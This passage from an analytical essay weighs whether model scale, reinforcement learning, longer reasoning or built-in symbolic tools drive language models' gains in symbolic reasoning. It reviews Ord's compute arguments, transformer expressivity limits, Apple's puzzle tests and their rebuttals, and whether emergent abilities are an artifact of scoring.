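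On a task that needs ten skills, a model with q at 0.9 and only ten steps succeeds 35 percent of the time. With q at 0.5, it succeeds about once in a thousand tries if it has ten steps, but 98 percent of the time if it has 30. Even with q at 0.3, 60 steps are enough for 99 percent. If q rises with model size, longer reasoning lowers the size at which success becomes likely. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use the theory to explain why written reasoning can bring out an ability on tasks where adding parameters had stopped helping. This fits Google's PaLM results on the letter task, where a smaller model with written steps did far better than the largest one without them.

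However, this generously assumes that every skill is equally hard to apply, that the chain can be as long as necessary, that an infallible judge picks the best of several attempts, and that memory is perfect, so a failed step wastes time but never spoils earlier progress. In a real derivation, an unnoticed error can spoil the result. If one step in a hundred contains such an error, a derivation of 300 steps is right only about 5 percent of the time, and adding steps makes it worse. So thinking time helps only to the extent that the model can find its own mistakes, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still sometimes gets trapped in incorrect lines of reasoning. More steps also can't supply a skill that the model never learned, because q is then zero.

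### Ord's argument that the gains are expensive

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that these methods work but doubts that they can drive progress for long. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet model that he took to be its base. He looked at how much better the reasoning model does with the same number of output tokens, then at how much more it gains from longer chains of thought.

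| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The chains were up to 30 times as long, and the user pays for them with every question. The evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, and Ord's assumption about the base model may be wrong. The gains from training and from longer chains are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long chains productively, so most of the 45 points on Mock AIME required both the training and the tokens. If he has identified the base model correctly, neither part of the gain required a larger network.

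His second argument is that reinforcement learning needs far more compute than inference to produce the same gain. Ord's *How well does RL scale* (2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. In one, 100 times the inference compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. In the other, 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The second slope is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20 to 80 percent through training would take about 10,000 times the compute. He then uses outside estimates that 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly one GPT generation, is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does, so matching one generation would take about a million times the reinforcement learning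 compute.

According to Ord, scaling up reinforcement learning still seemed to take little compute because developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for its Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He concluded that the period of gains from reinforcement learning for little extra compute was nearly over.

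Critics have challenged both Ord's measurement and his conclusion. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) points out that Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes OpenAI had stripped of numbers. It also cites a study in which a newer algorithm improved more than twice as steeply as the one DeepSeek used, although at much smaller scale than o1. If algorithms can change the slope that much, the millionfold figure applies only to the methods of 2024.

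A commenter on Ord's post suggested that the slope is poor because answers get longer during training, so each step takes more compute, and Ord largely accepted this explanation. R1's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during its training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Developers could reduce this effect by controlling the length of answers.

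On the recurring cost, Epoch replies that the price of a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. One OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and another used 5 million that December. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more tokens partly because they now take on bigger jobs, which would also cost more to give to a person. Usefulness depends on the cost relative to human labour, which Redwood suspects mostly did not rise in 2025. However, Redwood illustrates this with invented data and concedes that gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably depended on spending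 more relative to human cost.

A weaker form of Ord's argument still holds. Reinforcement learning can't keep growing tenfold at negligible cost, and the hardest problems will still be expensive to solve the first time. These costs limit how far reinforcement learning can go on its own, but they don't show that the next jump must come from more parameters.

### Whether the training adds abilities or draws them out

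A more fundamental objection is that reinforcement learning may only make a model more consistent at things it could already do. DeepSeek's own account gives this some support. In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute unlock it.

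In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested the idea by comparing base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues inferred that the training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had narrowed the range of solutions the model tries.

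Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability when the answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. A correct number is therefore weak evidence of a correct derivation. Later in 2025, Nvidia researchers also disputed the general conclusion in a paper called *ProRL*. They trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and found that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it made. Epoch AI likewise holds that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many of the long tasks used by the evaluator METR.

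The distinction matters less for long derivations. A base model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete the whole derivation about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model will complete it 36 percent of the time. The base model could already produce the derivation in principle, but too rarely to be useful, and a pass@k test with a few hundred attempts would almost certainly miss it. Yue's result is therefore better evidence about short problems, where a base model has a realistic chance of success, than about research-level proofs.

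### Whether this position competes with scaling or depends on it

The training described here works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems. If it solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6 percent of 16-answer groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Epoch says of R1 that reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model because rewards are less sparse at the beginning. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining data, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for the training to select. The company also improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared for R1, most of them R1's own worked solutions. These models got better at reasoning without getting larger, but their training depended on a much larger model.

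More training also helps even when a model has plenty of time to think. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and that performance stops improving after a certain number of tokens. By its estimate, a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times the inference compute to compensate. Harder and longer tasks require even more, because larger models gain more from each token on them. Long proofs are such tasks, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that thinking time can replace size.

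Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and a developer can get one through better data and algorithms as well as through size. Epoch notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 but does considerably worse on benchmarks, which Epoch attributes to V3's better algorithms. V3 has almost ten times as many total parameters as the Llama model but only about half as many active ones, so which model is larger depends on which parameters are counted.

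Reinforcement learning and pretraining compete for money. When the reinforcement stage cost a twentieth as much as pretraining, putting the next dollar there was an easy choice. The choice is harder once the two cost about the same, and pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. For a particular kind of symbolic problem, a developer can find out where to start by sampling the current model many times and checking the answers. If some are right, reinforcement learning can reward them. If none are, the developer has to improve the base model first or find easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

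## The case that no size is enough without built-in symbolic machinery

People who credit scale and people who credit training both expect a neural network to follow rules reliably, given enough parameters or enough practice. A third group thinks that a network trained on examples only approximates rules, however large it is, and that dependable arithmetic, logic and proof require an explicit symbolic component, such as a solver or a proof assistant. Some of them hold that learning from data can never reach exact logic. Others make the milder claim that a network's answers cannot be trusted until an exact method has checked them.

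### Rules and approximations

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for neurosymbolic systems since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list several weaknesses of purely neural models, two of which bear directly on symbolic reasoning. A network computes probabilities over possible outputs, so it may produce one that breaks a rule. It also tends to do badly on inputs unlike its training data, whereas the rules of multiplication hold for numbers of any length. Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI likely necessary for progress, though not sufficient on its own.

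In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus also counts recent models from Meta and xAI as failed tests of pure scaling. This is weak evidence, because both companies changed more than model size, and Marcus cites no result on symbolic tasks.

The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues in *Neurosymbolic AI* that a language model computes each step approximately, so errors build up along a chain of thought. Explicit rules avoid this problem because a conclusion drawn through a chain of implications, such as A implies B and B implies C, is as exact after a thousand steps as after one.

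D'Avila Garcez gives the example of a network that learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. Suppose an algorithm can extract a general rule from the trained network: if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C. The rule then applies to any number of towers, and also to handwritten digits, which the network never saw. He proposes a cycle of training a network a little, extracting rules from it, reasoning with them and building them back into a more compact network. For him, scaling means repeating this cycle more often.

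He admits that extraction is the bottleneck, and that extracting knowledge from a network as large as a language model may be impossible. Even if extraction succeeds, the network may have learned a false rule, and exact reasoning from that rule would preserve the error. Symbolic machinery prevents mistakes in applying rules, but someone still has to find the right rules.

### Dong and colleagues on syllogisms

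*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) makes the boldest recent version of the claim. It studies syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that together involve three terms. For example, if some lawyers are presidents and no presidents are scientists, then some lawyers are not scientists. Of the 256 forms of syllogism, 24 are valid.

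They define symbolic-level reasoning as the ability of a network to correctly identify every valid syllogism and construct a counter-example to every invalid one, including on inputs unlike its training data. They argue that learning from data cannot meet this standard, for two reasons.

The first argument for built-in symbolic machinery is that training data cannot separate all the valid forms of argument. "All A are B" and "all B are C" together imply that all A are C and also, if A is not empty (as traditional logic assumes), that some A are C. A language model filling the gap in "therefore, ... A are C" must divide a total probability of one between "all" and "some", so it can't give both correct answers 100 percent. This argument confuses the likelihood of a word with a judgement about validity, since a model asked about each conclusion separately can answer yes both times.

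The second reason is that recognising objects and reasoning place conflicting demands on a single network. It should fill in missing parts when it recognises objects, as people do when they see half a circle behind a box, but it must add nothing to the premises when it reasons. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the conflict with Euler Net, an image network that takes premises as pairs of coloured circles. Given two pictures that each contained only a green circle, it produced the conclusion that the blue circle contained the red one.

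They then tested language models on all 256 forms, in four wordings, asking whether the premises and conclusion could be true together. GPT-5's results follow.

| Terms used | Right decision, right explanation | Right decision, wrong explanation | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 239 | 16 | 1 |
| Doubled words, such as "City_Socrates" | 234 | 21 | 1 |
| Single letters | 236 | 15 | 5 |
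| Long random strings | 231 | 25 | 0 |

With random strings, GPT-5 made no wrong decisions but gave 25 wrong explanations. Dong and colleagues conclude that the symbolic level is impossible to reach, because training stops once accuracy is 100 percent. That does not follow, since a developer can also train on the explanations or on harder problems. Their own results are also evidence against it. The best score for getting both the decision and the explanation right rose from 46.9 percent for GPT-3.5 to 82.4 percent for a GPT-4 model and 93.4 percent for GPT-5. With ordinary words, the small GPT-5-nano scored 62.5 percent, about 31 points less than GPT-5.

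Euler Net shows a larger gap, scoring 99.8 percent on its standard test but only 56 percent on randomly drawn circles. Dong and colleagues had it generate new training examples from its own errors, and after 19 rounds it reached 97.8 percent. On a new test built from word meanings, the improved network scored 76 percent overall, with perfect scores on 8 of the 24 valid forms. The team also taught it to reject pictures with only one circle, but half-circles then confused it. Training on half-circles would leave the same problem with three-quarter circles, and so on.

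Euler Net is a specialised image network, so we can learn little from its scores about larger language models. The half-circles illustrate a better argument, that a finite test cannot prove a network will be right on every input, however large the network is. But a network may lack that proof and still be right every time anyone checks it.

### Kontorovich's conjectures

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, was also concerned about guarantees. *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, reports his conjecture that language models trained solely on natural language would not reason reliably at the level of a professional mathematician. He observed that almost everyone learns to speak without effort, but contributing to advanced mathematics takes years of training. He acknowledged that many researchers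 at Google and OpenAI were working to prove him wrong, and asked how anyone would certify that a model's answers were correct if they succeeded.

This led to Kontorovich's second conjecture, that AI would come to assist mathematicians by working back and forth with proof assistants. A language model would suggest directions, and the proof assistant would certify each step. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of data. All the libraries of formal proofs combined were far too small to train such a system, and people alone could never write enough. He hoped AI would help by translating known mathematics into formal language.

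AI's success in research mathematics counts against the spirit of his first conjecture but doesn't refute its wording, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 also learned from code and checked answers. His second conjecture was partly right. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with the proof assistant Lean, much as he described. But DeepSeek-R1 improved greatly at competition mathematics with checks only on its final answers, so progress doesn't require a proof assistant.

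### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The claim that no size is enough also has a precise mathematical form. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once and passes its results to the next, so a single pass through the network takes a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text is.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what a transformer can compute in one pass, before it writes any intermediate steps. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0 in that pass. These are the problems that circuits can solve when their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half the inputs are 1). The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but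 the longest path through the circuit can't grow. In other words, TC0 contains the problems that many simple processors can solve together in a fixed number of rounds.

Multiplication of long numbers is in TC0, because a circuit can compute and add the partial products in parallel. Following a chain of links is almost certainly not in TC0. Suppose a prompt lists numbered boxes in random order, and each box holds the number of another. Box 17 points to box 402, box 402 points to box 88, and the task is to find the box n links after box 17. If each layer follows one link, a network with 32 layers can follow at most 32 links.

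A faster method works in rounds. In each round, every box looks up the box it points to and copies that box's pointer. The pointers reach two links ahead after one round, four after two, and eight after three. Ten rounds cover 1,024 links, and twenty cover more than a million. The number of layers still has to grow with the chain's length, though only logarithmically.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this kind of doubling to prove that a transformer can determine whether any route connects two points in a graph if its depth grows logarithmically with the number of points. The construction takes 18 layers plus two for each doubling, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. However, the number of blank tokens it needs is the cube of the number of points. That is about two million for 128 points and roughly 10^28 for 2.1 billion,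 so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning.

Extra width does not lift the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length. They also trained transformers to track five objects through a series of shuffles, and measured how long a series the best models could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. According to their fitted lines, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 can follow about 23 shuffles. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while quadrupling the number of layers raises it to about 310. Either change roughly quadruples the parameters in the layers, so on this task adding layers helps far more than adding width for the same increase in size.

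Writing out intermediate steps can also get around this limit. If the model writes down each box as it reaches it, every new step is a single lookup, which a network of fixed depth can do. A chain of 1,000 links then takes about 1,000 written steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they can simulate any computer program. A transformer that writes only logarithmically many steps is still limited to problems in TC0.

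The theorem therefore supports the claim that no size is enough, but only for models that must answer at once. PaLM's results on joining the last letters of words are consistent with this, although that task is too short for the theorem to apply strictly. The theorem also depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) traces the limit to the parallel processing that makes training at massive scale practical, and concludes that any other architecture built for such scale would probably share it. The limit is therefore not a reason to abandon transformers. Lifting it also does not require a symbolic component. D'Avila Garcez himself says that a language model is not neurosymbolic merely because it reads and writes symbols.

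These results concern what a network could compute with the right parameters, but training may not find those parameters. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that a transformer can learn a general method for finding connections in a graph, but only from the right data. The model also has to carry out the method without errors, which gets harder as the chain gets longer.

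### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Apple researchers tested how well reasoning models carry out long procedures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because they could vary the difficulty while keeping the rules the same, and because a simulator could check every move. They used four:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
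- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change places.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on hard ones. In Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing it mostly began at three pairs, which take only 11. Near the point of collapse, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to follow it.

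Marcus thought these results confirmed his view, but critics objected to the tests. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that Apple had scored the models on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. He also argued that models stopped early because the lists of moves were so long, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones. He admitted that he had run too few trials for a firm result.

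In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They answered the objection about output length by locating the first wrong move. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. Lawsen's corrected arithmetic also shows that solutions for at least 12 disks fit within 64,000 tokens, so a hard output limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks.

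*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. But it easily solved solvable River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Puzzles with long solutions are therefore not always hard, and Apple's River Crossing results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

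The collapse in Tower of Hanoi may come partly from the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each extra disk. A model that makes each move correctly 99.7 percent of the time would solve seven disks in 68 percent of attempts, eight in 46 percent and ten in only 5 percent. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden failure when results are plotted against the number of disks. This is not the whole explanation, because Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. Apple's result still shows that reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for a few hundred steps. It does not show that models of every size would fail, because Apple compared models with and without reasoning training but did not vary size while holding everything else constant.

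Shojaee and colleagues rejected the suggestion that models should have used programs. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appeared in the training data, so a correct program would reveal little about reasoning. They compared a model using a program to a student who asks to use software in an integration exam. That is a fair reason to forbid tools in a test of unaided reasoning, but not when people need a correct answer.

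### Whether a model that calls a solver is a victory for scale

Models now routinely write programs and run them. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and a program of a few lines prints them all without a mistake. Supporters of larger models and supporters of built-in symbolic machinery can both claim this success, because the network writes the program and the interpreter executes it accurately.

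Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He bases this on leaked source code, in which he describes a central component of 3,167 lines that consists largely of hand-written if-then rules. In his view, any system that runs code hands an important part of the work to symbolic AI. d'Avila Garcez largely agrees. He says a model becomes part of a neurosymbolic system when it generates a program and has it executed, though writing a network in Python doesn't make it neurosymbolic.

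Some experimental evidence also supports this case. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a Tufts University study that compared neural models for controlling robots with a hybrid that included a symbolic planner. On Tower of Hanoi with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the best neural model 34 percent. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models never did. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was purpose-built, so the result doesn't show that a general system needs a planner of its own.

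Those who credit scale can reply that interpreters and solvers have existed for decades, but none could read a question in English, work out which program would answer it and correct that program after an error. Language models made this possible, and nobody had to build the rules of Tower of Hanoi into them. An interpreter is also a general tool, unlike the hand-coded chess knowledge that Sutton warned against. Claude Code contains if-then rules, but so does almost all software, and Marcus cites no experiment that changed Claude Code's rules while keeping the model the same.

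The answer depends partly on what counts as built-in symbolic machinery. Belle and Marcus acknowledge a debate over whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver, but they don't settle it. If every system that runs code counts as neurosymbolic, almost any future success will confirm the claim, and the claim will predict little. It is more informative if "built-in" means machinery that designers add for a particular kind of reasoning. Under that definition, a model that learns to use a general-purpose computer is evidence against the claim.

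Researchers could separate the contributions of the network and the interpreter by testing models of several sizes with the same interpreter and then without it. It would be strong evidence against the view that no size is enough if larger models without tools became reliable on derivations far longer than any in their training, and evidence for it if their errors kept accumulating at the same rate regardless of size. The research problems that models have already solved make the strongest version of this view hard to defend, unless its supporters also count the programs that check answers during training as symbolic machinery.

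The milder claim is better supported, because even a very capable model can produce a convincing proof with a gap in it. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies increasingly see combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). A proof assistant provides that precision for a model of any size.

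Tools can also reduce the size a model needs. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), non-transformer models learned to use a search tool on a graph problem, then solved versions with 1,000 nodes, larger than any in their training. A network that cannot make 255 moves without an error may still be able to write a short program that makes them. Writing code helps most when someone already knows a procedure. An open conjecture has no known procedure to code, so the network has to come up with the idea for a proof before a proof assistant can check it.

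## Whether sudden jumps are real or an effect of scoring

The argument that larger models will bring the next jump depends on past jumps having been real. Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities as ones that nobody can predict simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Critics replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If all of them did, there is no threshold to look for, and results from small models should be enough to forecast what a larger one will do.

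### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used a short calculation to argue that scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer takes k steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k steps are right is p^k. With k = 20, raising accuracy on each step by nine points, from 90 to 99 percent, raises the share of fully correct answers from 12 to 82 percent.

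The scaling law explains why p should rise smoothly. If the average loss on each token of the answer is L, the model gives the right token a probability of about e^(−L), and it gets all k tokens right with probability of about e^(−kL). The table applies this to a 20-token answer, using invented figures in which the loss halves with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Each token right | All 20 tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer |
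|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 14% | 1.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.025 | 98% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens roughly halves with each step up in model size, but the share of perfect answers, taken alone, makes the ability seem to be missing below 10 billion parameters and then to appear.

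Small tests make the effect worse. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model in the table has about a 3 percent chance of getting any answer right, so it will almost certainly score zero. Large gaps in size between models also make the effect worse. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Any progress between the last two shows up as a single jump, even if it would have looked gradual with more models in between.

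### What happened when the scoring changed

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic, one of the clearest cases in the 2022 survey, by having the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for a perfect answer, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the model's answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers returned to all-or-nothing scoring with many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

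They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks used to compare models. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The team also produced jumps through the choice of score in networks that compress and rebuild images. As the networks grew, their errors shrank steadily, but the number of images rebuilt to within a chosen error rose suddenly.

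This is good evidence that scoring can create an apparent threshold, and that it did so for GPT-3's arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that large models might still have emergent abilities of other kinds.

Edit distance is also an odd way to measure arithmetic. In the multiplication 347 × 26, forgetting one carry gives 8982, which is three edits away from the correct answer, 9022. An answer of 9023 may be a guess, yet it is only one edit away. If edit distance improves smoothly, the model's answers look more and more like the right one, but this does not necessarily mean that it is gradually learning to multiply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, adds that modular arithmetic and several translation tasks still show discontinuities. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer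 and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench. Four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall below their cut-off for a jump, though most people would call the last step one.

### Tasks that stay at chance until loss is low enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in pretraining loss rather than model size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size or length of training. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese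 collection of exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

To answer the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with smooth measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the same loss. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that always answers A with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 counts as progress. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model scored below 0.75 on the four tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues saw the jump disappear.

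This is evidence that some thresholds are real, but Du and colleagues used smooth measures only for the two sets of exam questions. For GSM8K, the set closest to symbolic reasoning, they counted only whether the final answer was right. A word problem takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong, so scores could have stayed near zero while the models were improving. The scores also rose gradually from the threshold at 2.2 rather than jumping.

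Du and colleagues' result is a more controlled version of Pachocki's argument that abilities appear at particular losses, because they kept the training data and the method of splitting text into tokens the same. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to their own text. They also warn that larger models may not bring new tipping points.

### Thresholds as a change in the odds

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with 200 different seeds at every size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model could succeed only by learning a method that works on sums longer than those it trained on.

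At many sizes, some models handled the longer sums well and others failed, with few in between. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they measured each model's loss on the worst token of each answer, a measure that changes smoothly, so the split was not an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. As they made the models larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

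To see how this produces a threshold, suppose that training succeeds 10, 30, 70 and 95 percent of the time at four increasing sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 42 percent chance of seeing the ability first appear at the third size and then stay. The chance that it first appears at the second size and stays is 18 percent, as is the chance that it appears only at the fourth. Three laboratories could therefore report three different thresholds even if their odds of success were identical. This may partly explain why the thresholds in the 2022 survey varied so much between families of models, although they also differed in their data and training.

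Size also set a hard minimum. No one-layer model, however wide, learned to add numbers longer than those in its training data, even though it was perfect on the lengths it had trained on. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. (An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use.) Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A model big enough to learn a skill may therefore still need to be much bigger before it is likely to learn it.

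Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing models, erased the final attention layer and the output layer, and retrained each model 80 times with different random seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which scored below guessing, while every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as guessing or better. When MMLU made up more than a fifth of the data, all 80 runs of the smaller model also reached that level. The runs that failed had mostly not learned to give a valid option, so the experiment is better evidence about answering in the required format than about reasoning.

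### What changes inside the network

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found jumps of this kind within single training runs. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied between seeds, but larger models improved earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some runs of smaller models never did.

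The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that something specific had changed in the network. They also trained small models to predict rows of symbols in which every symbol depends on three neighbours in the row above. Learning became more abrupt as the rows got longer, even though the rule stayed equally simple, and with 512 symbols per row no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the right three symbols, the models began to learn after about 100 steps at every row length.

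Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are elementary and that their Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters. The jumps they recorded also came mostly during training, not with increases in model size. Even so, a sudden rise in the probability of one token is hard to explain as an effect of scoring. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

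### Why a jump from compounding still matters

Even where p^k explains a jump completely, someone who needs a correct derivation has no use for one that is 95 percent right. The formula also gives the number of steps, H, in a derivation that a model can complete with probability s. Since p^H = s, H = ln s / ln p. For a 50 percent chance of success, H is ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
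|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

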